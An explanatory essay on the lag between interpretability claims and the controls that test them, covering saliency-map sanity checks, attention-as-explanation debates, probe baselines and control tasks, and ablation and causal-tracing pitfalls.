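# The lag between new interpretability claims and the methods that test them

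## Interpretability claims and what it takes to test one

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers publish claims about what happens inside a network, for example that certain pixels decided an image's label, or that one part of a language model holds information on whether a noun is singular. Such a claim can look convincing and still be wrong. Often the comparison that could have exposed the mistake has appeared months or years later, after other people had built on the claim. The validation lag is the time between the claim and that comparison.

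Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so researchers have to work backwards to explain its inner workings. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide this work into taking the network apart, describing what the parts do, and then validating the descriptions. They treat a description as a hypothesis until someone validates it, and they complain that the field has commonly confused hypotheses with conclusions.

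### Activations and layers

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

The transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, first turns each word or word fragment of a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Every layer then adds something to that list. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write the running total after layer ℓ, which researchers call the residual stream, as

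h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

where h_0 is the embedding, Attn_k is the output of the attention step (which moves information between words) and MLP_k is the output of a step that transforms each word's numbers separately. The formula matters for testing in a couple of ways. The total starts from the embedding, so much of what a researcher reads off a late layer may have been in the input all along. And since the parts simply add up, a researcher can delete or overwrite one contribution and watch what happens to the output.

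### Four kinds of claim

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a claim falsifiable if targeted tests or interventions could in principle prove it wrong. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) says that researchers should also describe concretely what a null outcome would look like. That outcome depends on the kind of claim.

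Some interpretability claims are about which parts of the input led to the output. A saliency method scores each pixel or word by its influence on the output, usually as a heatmap. If a cat's ears light up, the researcher concludes that the ears led the network to answer "cat". But if the ears still light up after someone scrambles the network's weights, the map reflects the picture and not the network, and the claim is false. Leavitt and Morcos describe another requirement, set out by Sundararajan and colleagues in 2017, that a method should give a score to any feature that changes the prediction and none to features the network does not depend on. They also explain that a bad map is easy to miss because many of these methods pick out edges, which also catch the human eye, so the map looks right whether or not it reflects the network.

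Other claims are that a network encodes some property, such as a word's part of speech. The usual evidence comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the labels of examples from the network's activations at one layer. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks what that score should be compared with to tell whether it is high or low. If a probe does no better than chance on new examples, it doesn't support the claim that the activations encode the property. If it does as well on an untrained copy of the network as on the trained one, that counts against the claim that training put the property there.

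Testing a causal claim requires an intervention. Researchers can ablate a component, which means removing it or blanking it out, or they can use activation patching, which replaces its activation with one from a different input. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of taking activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is" and inserting them while the network processes "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the patched component matters for the difference between the prompts. This patch cannot identify components that handle what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Two results would be evidence against a causal claim: the behaviour does not change when the component is removed, or removing randomly chosen components of the same size does equal damage.

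If deleting a component doesn't change a model's behaviour, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the component has no causal effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy an input X that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. Setting A to 0 doesn't change the output, because B still copies X, and the same is true of setting B to 0. But forcing A to 1 when X is 0 flips the output from 0 to 1. So A does have a causal effect, which an experimenter would miss by only deleting one node at a time.

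The most ambitious claims are that a direction in a model's activation space stands for a concept, such as refusing a request. The activations at a layer are a point in this space, which has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers may find the direction with a probe, or with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The claim fails if the activations point strongly in that direction when the concept is absent. It also fails if pushing the activations along the direction doesn't change the relevant behaviour, or changes a lot of unrelated behaviour.

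How strongly a researcher words a claim decides what can refute it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims by a scheme from the theory of causation that separates associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. Refusal is their example:

- If activations predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer. It does not follow that the layer computes refusal.
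- If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there works under the tested conditions. It does not follow that this is the refusal mechanism, or that the effect extends to new kinds of attack.
- For one prompt on which the model wrongly complied, a researcher may want to know which change would have produced a refusal. An answer holds for that run of the network, and carrying it over to other prompts takes a model of how the parts interact.

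### Four kinds of test

A control with randomised parts keeps the method but randomises something else, and that choice determines what the control can detect. Randomising the model's weights tests whether training matters. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe has found any real association. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) permutes the labels in the probe's training set but leaves the activations and test labels unchanged, so a probe that still scored well would point to a fault in the procedure. Testing a causal claim requires random components instead, matched in size to the ones the researcher has singled out.

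Of the four tests, only ablation and patching change the network's computation while it runs, so only they give direct evidence about causes. Belinkov explains why a probe cannot replace them. Researchers train the probe after the network, in a separate step that does not involve the network's original task, so the probe may well find information that the network never uses.

A test on new data separates explanations that fit the old data equally well. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, and toy training data in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine article "el". The training data can't show whether this is a "doctor" neuron or a "male" neuron. The difference is important because a "doctor" neuron would mean the model is inferring gender from profession, while a "male" neuron would only express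 gender information the model already has. Sentences about female doctors or male nurses would show which reading is correct. A similar problem occurs with real data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes meant to detect a language learner's proficiency tended to pick up the language and topic of the texts.

The last kind of test is a comparison with a simpler method. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* also trains a classifier only on fragments of three to five characters from the text. If that classifier matched the probe, these fragments would be enough to explain the probe's success without the model's internals.

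*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) shows how much a well-chosen comparison can weaken a result. The study probed a 70-billion-parameter language model for signs of an unusual type of response. The probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.83 to 0.87 in the later layers and beat all 200 runs with shuffled labels. An identical probe on a one-billion-parameter model that never produced such responses still reached 0.72. The prompts that triggered the behaviour were more ambiguous than the rest, and any competent model encodes ambiguity. Shuffling the labels could not have revealed this problem, because the link between ambiguity and the labels is real. The comparison with the smaller model left a margin of 14 points. The study then intervened on the activations, since a probe shows only that the information is present.

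### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model encodes tense. Half of the test sentences are about the past, so guessing gives 50%. A probe on the trained network scores 82%, and the same probe retrained on a copy of the network with random weights scores 76%. These figures are made up.

| Comparison | Gap | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
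| Trained network (82%) with guessing (50%) | 32 points | A classifier can decode tense from the activations |
| Random weights (76%) with guessing (50%) | 26 points | Most of that information is available without training |
| Trained network (82%) with random weights (76%) | 6 points | Training made tense easier to read off |

A paper that reported only the 82% and the 50% would show that tense is decodable. But only 6 of the 32 points between those figures would support a further claim that the model had *learned* to represent tense.

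The probe scores high on random weights because words like "yesterday" and "walked" indicate the tense, and random layers scramble them without erasing them, so the probe can learn to undo enough of the scrambling. *No Training Required* (2019) found that much of the power of sentence encoders comes from the word embeddings they start with, which even random methods can exploit, and recommended a randomly initialised encoder as a baseline. The 6 points measure what the later layers add if the random copy keeps the trained embeddings, but they also include whatever training put into the embeddings if those are random too.

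With 1,000 test sentences for each score, and treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is √[(0.82 × 0.18 + 0.76 × 0.24) / 1,000], or about 1.8 points. The 6-point gap is more than three times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 sentences, the standard error is 5.7 points and the gap could easily be due to chance. Testing only one random copy also gives weak evidence, since another draw of the weights might score 73% or 79%.

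A probe's settings can greatly change how much training appears to matter. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports that probes on an untrained vision network explained 33% of the variance in the target with a fixed penalty on the probe's weights, and 66% when the researchers tuned the penalty. For the trained network, the figure rose only from 88% to 91%. Tuning the penalty, a detail many readers would skip, therefore cut the apparent benefit of training from 55 percentage points to 25.

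The table doesn't show that the model uses tense when it writes. To test that, the researcher would have to remove the tense information from the activations and see whether the model starts getting its verbs wrong. The table also doesn't show that the probe detects tense rather than, say, a newspaper style that happens to go with past events. Ruling that out would require sentences from other sources.

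### Validation lag and adoption lag

The validation lag is the time from the first publication of a kind of claim to the first published test that could have shown it false. Both dates refer to the first public version, including preprints and workshop papers, because other researchers can start relying on a claim from that day. This choice can shift a date by a year. For example, Belinkov dates one early probing study to 2017 but notes that it appeared as a preprint in 2016. The lag ends whether the claim passes or fails the test, and it is zero when the test appears in the same paper as the claim.

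The adoption lag is the additional time before researchers routinely run the test in new papers. It has no single end date, since "routinely" is a matter of degree and someone has to count papers to establish it. This is probably the more important of the two lags for someone reading a new result, because a control published years ago doesn't help if the new paper omits it.

Neither lag is easy to measure, because it is a matter of judgement which claim and which test count as the first. The first claim could be a 2010 paper by Baehrens and colleagues, which Leavitt and Morcos include among saliency methods, or the gradient heatmaps that Simonyan and colleagues made public in December 2013. The first test could be the randomisation checks that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2018, which *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) features prominently, or one of the critical tests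 from 2017 that Leavitt and Morcos cite. Depending on these choices, the lag is between about three and eight years. The 2018 date is also open to dispute, because Yona and Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the tasks in those experiments introduced a confounder, so some of the conclusions may be artefacts of the tasks.

The wording of a claim causes the same problem with probes. Belinkov traces the first probing studies to 2015, random-weight baselines to 2018 and a control based on random labels to 2019. The baselines and the control help test the claim that the network has learned something. The weaker claim that a property is decodable can be tested by comparing the probe with always guessing the most common label, and some studies from 2017 made that comparison.

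Researchers also run some controls that they never report. Barez and colleagues say that interpretability papers may leave out negative results and failure cases. If a researcher tried random weights, saw the method fail and dropped the project, the literature has no record of it, so the published lag can be longer than the time it took someone to discover the failure.

Selection is the worst of the problems. The famous cases became famous because a late test went badly. A claim that passes a late test gets little attention, and one published with its control gets even less, so a collection of well-known cases will tend to exaggerate both the typical delay and how often claims fail. Such a collection can also understate the typical delay, because a claim that no one has tested has no end date and is left out of any list of lags, however old it is. Case histories can show that long delays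 happen and roughly how long they have been, but measuring how common they are requires surveys that select papers regardless of outcome.

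## Saliency maps, attention and probes: when the first controls arrived

Between 2013 and 2016, researchers began using saliency maps, attention weights and probes to explain what neural networks were doing. The best-known controls for all three appeared between June 2018 and September 2019. Most involve little more than shuffling something and running the method again.

### Saliency maps

The gradient heatmap dates from December 2013, when Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the network's score for a class such as "dog". If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would give the ranking. A deep network's score isn't a weighted sum, but it behaves much like one for small changes to a given image. Each pixel's weight is then its gradient, the rate at which the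 score changes as that pixel changes, and the heatmap shows the size of the gradient at every pixel.

A bright pixel is therefore one where a small change would move the score a lot. This follows from calculus and needs no test. But people took the maps to show that the bright pixels had led the network to its answer, which is a much stronger claim.

Simonyan and colleagues tested only whether their maps could locate objects. They used the maps as the starting point for a colour-based segmentation and drew a box around the result. With five guesses allowed per image, this method was wrong on 46.4% of images in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, compared with 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network that never saw object locations in training. But the result doesn't show that the maps reflect the network, because objects often stand out from their background whatever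 the network's weights are. A month earlier, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) had tested its own network more directly by covering parts of an image and seeing how the classifier's output changed.

Later methods made cleaner pictures. Guided backpropagation, from December 2014, sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network. Integrated gradients adds up gradients over a series of images from a blank picture to the real one, then multiplies the total by the pixel values. Grad-CAM makes a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer.

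Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested these methods in October 2018. Their weight-randomisation check works like this:

1. Compute the saliency map of an image for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue down through the network until no trained weights are left. For Inception v3, a large image classifier, this took 17 steps.
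4. At each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

The label-randomisation check compares a network trained on correct labels with one trained on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. Adebayo and colleagues trained the second network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of its training images, though it did no better than guessing on new images. If a saliency method produces the same map for both networks, the map can't explain what the first network learned about how images relate to labels.

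Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on it, failed because their maps did not change however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised.

Integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network's weights were randomized, but their rank correlation with the original map, counting positive and negative scores separately, fell to zero almost at once. The outline survives because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values. Where a pixel is zero, the product is zero whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background yields a digit-shaped map even if the gradient is noise.

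Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no neural network, and some looked strikingly similar. They explained the similarity for a network with a single layer of 3×3 filters. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the units around it are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so every pixel there gets the same value, but it changes at an edge. Edges therefore show up in the map even if the filter is random.

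Four months earlier, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, had published a test of whether the highlighted pixels matter. Other researchers had already tested this by deleting the pixels and measuring how far accuracy fell. But a network may fail on such images simply because it saw nothing like them in training. When Hooker and colleagues deleted a random 90% of pixels from ImageNet images, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.53%, so most of the fall had come from the unfamiliar images and not from lost information.

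Their remedy, remove and retrain, ranks the pixels of every image with the saliency method, replaces the top-ranked ones with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. The better the ranking, the more accuracy should fall. Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carried information, using the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones started to disappear.

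On three large image datasets, gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did no better than an edge filter, and worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. Two methods that combine 15 noisy maps of the same image, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, beat the random ranking by a wide margin.

Gradient maps thus pass one test and fail the other. These results are compatible, because a map can depend on the trained weights and still be bad at finding the most informative pixels. Remove and retrain could also penalise a correct map, because it tests a new network rather than the one that produced the maps. If an image contains the same information in two places and the original network used only one of them, the new network can learn from the other.

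Hooker and colleagues published their test four and a half years after the first heatmaps, and Adebayo and colleagues published theirs four months later, in October 2018. Guided backpropagation, which failed most clearly, had by then been in use for three years and ten months. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a 2016 paper by Mahendran and Vedaldi, who showed that some maps of this type barely depend on which neuron they explain. If that counts as the first test, the lag is three years or less. People had begun to apply the methods before the 2018 tests. Leavitt and Morcos cite nine medical-imaging papers that used them, five of them from 2016 or 2017.

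### Objections to the randomisation check

Yona and Greenfeld criticized the check itself in 2021. They pointed out that each picture in a standard collection of handwritten digits contains nothing but the digit. A good map of the trained network highlights the digit, and a map of an untrained network may too, because there is nothing else to highlight. The two maps would then match even if the saliency method worked perfectly.

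They therefore built tasks where the correct map does not simply highlight "the object". In one, they put together two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and gave the pair the espresso's label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so this time it passed.

This shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training. But the original problem remains, because the trained and untrained maps are still nearly identical for ordinary digits, and someone looking at one map cannot tell whether training shaped it. Yona and Greenfeld also rely on example maps that readers compare by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues warned against. Their other conclusion, that the check may be so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from bad ones, seems more important to me than their defense of one method.

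Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that a map of pure noise passes very easily. In the check, low similarity between the two maps counts as a pass. One common similarity score compares the maps patch by patch and contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within the patch of each map, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.05 and C is 0.001. For identical maps the covariance is also 0.05 and the factor is 1. For two unrelated noise maps the covariance is zero and the factor is about 0.01, a nearly perfect result for maps that contain no information. This may be part of the reason why plain gradients, which are noisy, do so well.

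Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should not change completely when someone randomises only the upper layers. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so the lake should stay dark in the maps from before and after randomisation. This argument no longer applies once every layer is random, and the guided backpropagation maps had not changed even then. But guided backpropagation beat plain gradients when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. A researcher who picks a saliency method by test score will therefore choose differently depending on the test.

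Researchers have used both tests. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) cites eleven papers, from 2019 to 2025, that used remove and retrain to compare saliency methods, and reports that the test has a persistent bias towards blurry maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the weight-randomisation check on a new image classifier and took the low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation as a sign that they highlight the regions the model uses. The check can't support that conclusion, because noise would also have passed.

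### Attention weights

Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention for machine translation in September 2014. In the networks of that period, an encoder reads a text and produces a list of numbers h_t for each word t. Attention gives each word a weight α_t, with all the weights adding up to 1, and the network bases its answer on the weighted average

h_α = Σ α_t h_t

Attention weights can seem to explain a network's output. If a network classifies a film review as negative and "waste" has the largest weight, then "waste" seems to be the reason. In 2016, Li and colleagues described attention as an important way to explain how neural models work.

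In February 2019, Jain and Wallace wrote in *Attention is not Explanation* that they knew of no formal evaluation of the assumption that attention makes models interpretable. One of them had himself presented attention as a source of interpretability. They tested the assumption mainly on LSTMs, which read text word by word, in text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

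Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output when the word is removed. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For an LSTM reading film reviews, τ was 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.30 with removing words. For newsgroup posts it was between 0.05 and 0.14. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with the gradient rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM caused the low correlations, because its numbers for one word can contain information from every other word in the text.

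Next they kept the hidden states h_t fixed, shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, this changed the predicted probability by only 0.006. Shuffling also made little difference in many other cases, even when a single word had held most of the weight. Diabetes diagnosis from hospital notes was an exception. When the network had predicted diabetes, shuffling changed the output a lot, probably because a few words in the notes strongly indicate the diagnosis.

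In their last test, they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while leaving the output almost unchanged, within 0.01 for classification. They often found weights that differed by nearly the maximum possible amount. In the film review, the new weights moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not the ground truth either, and that the network might never produce the weights their search had found. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) emphasized the second point in their reply six months later, *Attention is not not Explanation*. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace had bypassed those parameters and chosen new weights separately for each text. The average film review in the data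 has 179 words and the output is one number, so it is hardly surprising that many sets of weights lead to the same output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also added controls that Jain and Wallace's paper lacked. They trained networks whose attention weights were fixed to be equal for all words. On two news datasets this made almost no difference (F1 scores of 0.960 against 0.964, and 0.934 against 0.942), so shuffling the weights on those datasets could not have revealed much. They also retrained the original network with eight random seeds to see how much attention weights vary between runs. The weights varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for that group less impressive.

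They then trained an entire network to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. This worked, but the attention differed less than in the earlier search. Finally, they gave the attention weights to a simple model that looks at each word without context. If the alternative weights were as good an explanation as the original ones, they should have been as useful to this model.

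| Dataset | Original network | Equal attention | Simple model with original weights | Simple model with alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

On three of the four datasets the alternative weights were much less useful. This is good evidence that trained attention weights contain information about which words matter. It is weaker evidence that they show why the network gave its answer, since the simple model is a different network. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing and confirmed that alternative weights exist. They thought this should make anyone looking for the one true explanation in an attention map more cautious. Much of the remaining disagreement is about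 whether an explanation must be unique.

Their trained adversary has drawn criticism too. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that training the second network to copy the first one's predictions, including its mistakes, pushes it towards similar attention weights and limits the search for different ones. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the procedure on question answering and sentence inference but could not produce different attention weights.

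The lag is four years and five months if it starts with the attention mechanism in September 2014, and a little over two years if it starts with the explicit statement by Li and colleagues in December 2016. The shorter figure is probably too short, because papers had been making similar claims since at least 2015.

Researchers still read attention maps as explanations, now mostly in transformers. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tried to use the maps this way but gave up after testing them. The maps still looked linguistically structured when the researchers shuffled the word embeddings, added noise or swapped positions. By the middle layers, the numbers at each word's position had also become a mixture of several words, so a line drawn from "Labradoodle" to "dog" may not connect those two words. The researchers judged the structure by eye, but many people also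 use these maps that way.

### Probes

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, October 2016) proposed training a linear classifier on each layer of a network and compared these probes to thermometers. In ResNet-50, the probes' error in naming the object fell from 94% near the input to 31% near the output. The paper, which Alain and Bengio later revised, also includes probes on an untrained network for handwritten digits, whose random layers cut the error from 8% to 2%. They presented this as an interesting fact about random layers, and other researchers later used the same comparison as a control.

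Counted from this paper, the lags for the different claims about probes are:

| Claim | Test | Time since October 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| The property is decodable | Comparison with guessing | None |
| Training put it there | Random encoders, 2018 | About two years |
| The activations supply the answer, not the probe | Control tasks, September 2019 | Two years and eleven months |
| The network uses the property | Amnesic probing, June 2020 | Three years and eight months |

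Counting from the first probing studies in 2015 would add about a year to each delay. The figure for random encoders would be zero if the digit experiment counts as a test and was in the first version of the paper. The last figure is also debatable because researchers had deleted single units from image networks by 2018.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were worried that a powerful probe could learn a task by itself. Take a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. It could recognise each word from the activations and memorise the usual label, without the network having worked out any grammar. To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45. If "dog" draws label 17, then every "dog" in the data has label 17. A probe can only do well on this control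 task by memorising. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, so its selectivity was 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. It was slightly more accurate than the linear probe on parts of speech, but it can memorise random labels almost as well as it learns the real ones. On a task about sentence structure, another small neural network scored higher on the random labels (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%).

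Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. Probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4. Probes may be more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to recognise there, not because it represents parts of speech better.

Selectivity has problems of its own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language because "love" must always have the same label, though in real sentences it can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to the control task is therefore pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity,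 but other experiments in the same paper suggested the opposite. Selectivity relies on the assumption that the activations don't help with the random labels, which can be false. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the probe learned the task without help from the activations.

Neither a random encoder nor a control task can show whether the network uses the information. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests this by removing the property from the activations and measuring what happens to the network's behaviour. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lays out the steps for grammatical information in a model that predicts words:

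1. Check that the activations contain the information.
2. Remove it and see whether the predictions get worse.
3. Remove the same amount of random information and check that this does less damage.
4. Put the grammatical information back and see whether performance recovers.

Without the third step, a drop in performance might only mean that any damage to the activations lowers it. *Amnesic Probing* found that high probe accuracy does not mean the model uses the property for its main task. However, the method depends on removing only the target property. If the procedure also removes other information, the property will seem more important to the task than it is, so the 2025 paper proposes more precise ways to remove it.

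Some new probing papers do use these controls. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) built a control task for parts of speech as Hewitt and Liang had described. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the idea for probes that predicted whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. To control for this, the study shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes still beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

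Other recent work suggests that many researchers still leave the controls out. Abdelhalim and colleagues write that studies often treat accurate prediction of a word's properties from its embedding as proof that the model has the corresponding knowledge. When they shuffled the properties, the score on one dataset fell from 0.25 to 0.10. They call the shuffled scores nearly the same as the real ones. Their numbers don't support that, but 0.10 is still ten times the score for random values. A more telling result came from replacing the words' correct categories with random ones, which lowered the score only from 0.25 to 0.23. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained a probe on a language model with random weights and could still predict, better than chance, whether film reviews were positive. Comparing trained networks with random ones removed some false findings and made many effects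 much smaller. Neither paper counts how many studies omit the controls.

### Controls published with the method

Some researchers published a control at the same time as their method, so the validation lag was zero for the claim it tested. In April 2017, Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, which looks for single units in an image network that respond to a recognisable concept such as "lamp". They claimed that these units are more than what anyone would find by searching through enough directions in activation space. To test this, they rotated the space at random, which made each new unit a mixture of the old ones but kept all the information in the layer. If the original units had been nothing special, the number of concept detectors should have stayed about the same, but it fell sharply.

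Kim and colleagues did something similar in November 2017 with concept activation vectors. To find a direction for "striped", they trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of random images. They measured how often a small step in that direction raised the network's score for "zebra". Any two sets of images will produce some direction, even if neither set has a theme. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with many random sets in place of the striped images, and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from the random scores.

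These controls tested for only the most obvious way each method could fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites papers from 2023 and 2024 that found inconsistent and highly variable results in concept-based explanations, at least five years after the method was published with its control.

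## Ablation and activation patching: tests that needed controls of their own

Probes and attention maps show only correlations, so many researchers turned to experiments that change a network's activations and measure the effect on its output. But these experiments can also give misleading results, and researchers relied on several of them before anyone had checked how they could mislead. In the cases below, the check came eight months to about four years later.

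### What to put in place of a component

An ablation has to replace the output it removes with something. *The Neuroscience Lens*, an online guide to testing claims about circuits, distinguishes three options:

- Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. Later layers may never have received such an input in training, so part of the damage can come from the unfamiliar zeros and not from the loss of the component.
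- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many texts. This removes what is particular to the current text and keeps the constant part.
- Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different text, so later layers receive realistic but irrelevant information.

Suppose a component adds 9, 10 or 11 to the score of the correct answer, depending on the text, and 10 on average. On a text where it adds 11, zero ablation lowers the score by 11, mean ablation lowers it by 1, and resampling from a text where it adds 9 lowers it by 2. Zero ablation makes the component look very important, although nearly all of its contribution is the same for every text.

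Activation patching is a resample ablation with a carefully chosen pair of inputs. Researchers often use it to restore an answer:

1. Run the model on a normal prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, for which it no longer gives the right answer.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but put back one stored activation from the normal run.

A common score is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

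score = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_normal − P_corrupted)

In one experiment, a model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle. The probability fell to 0.001 after researchers corrupted the landmark's name. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.4, the score would be 0.399 / 0.922, or 0.43.

The score depends on whether the formula uses probabilities or their logarithms. An activation that raised the probability from 0.001 to only 0.01 would score 0.01 with probabilities but 0.34 with their logarithms. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that this kind of choice can change which components rank highest.

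The direction of the patch matters too. Restoring an activation in a corrupted run tests whether it is enough to recover the answer, while corrupting it in a normal run tests whether the answer depends on it. An activation can be sufficient without being necessary if the model has a backup that produces the same answer.

### Where a model stores facts

In February 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues used this restoration procedure, which they called causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to look for where a language model stores facts. They corrupted the subject of each sentence by adding random noise to its embeddings. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last word fragment of the subject, brought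 back 8.7 points. At that position, restoring the MLP layers, which process each word separately, brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject.

Meng and colleagues then tested this with an editing method, ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris, for example. Edits carried over best to reworded prompts when made in the middle layers, close to where tracing had found the strongest effects. The researchers took this as confirmation.

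But that comparison was between two averages over many facts. Eleven months later, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gets right. For many of these facts, tracing pointed to layers well outside the usual editing range. If tracing finds where a fact is, an edit at a given layer should work best for the facts that tracing places there. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

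One reason for caution is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result held when Hase and colleagues scored the edits on reworded prompts and on similar subjects. They also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variance.

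Hase and colleagues think causal tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing finds where information about a fact passes through the network, while editing finds where someone can override that information. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one layer is weak evidence of where the fact was originally stored. The tracing results could still be correct, but editing no longer confirms them.

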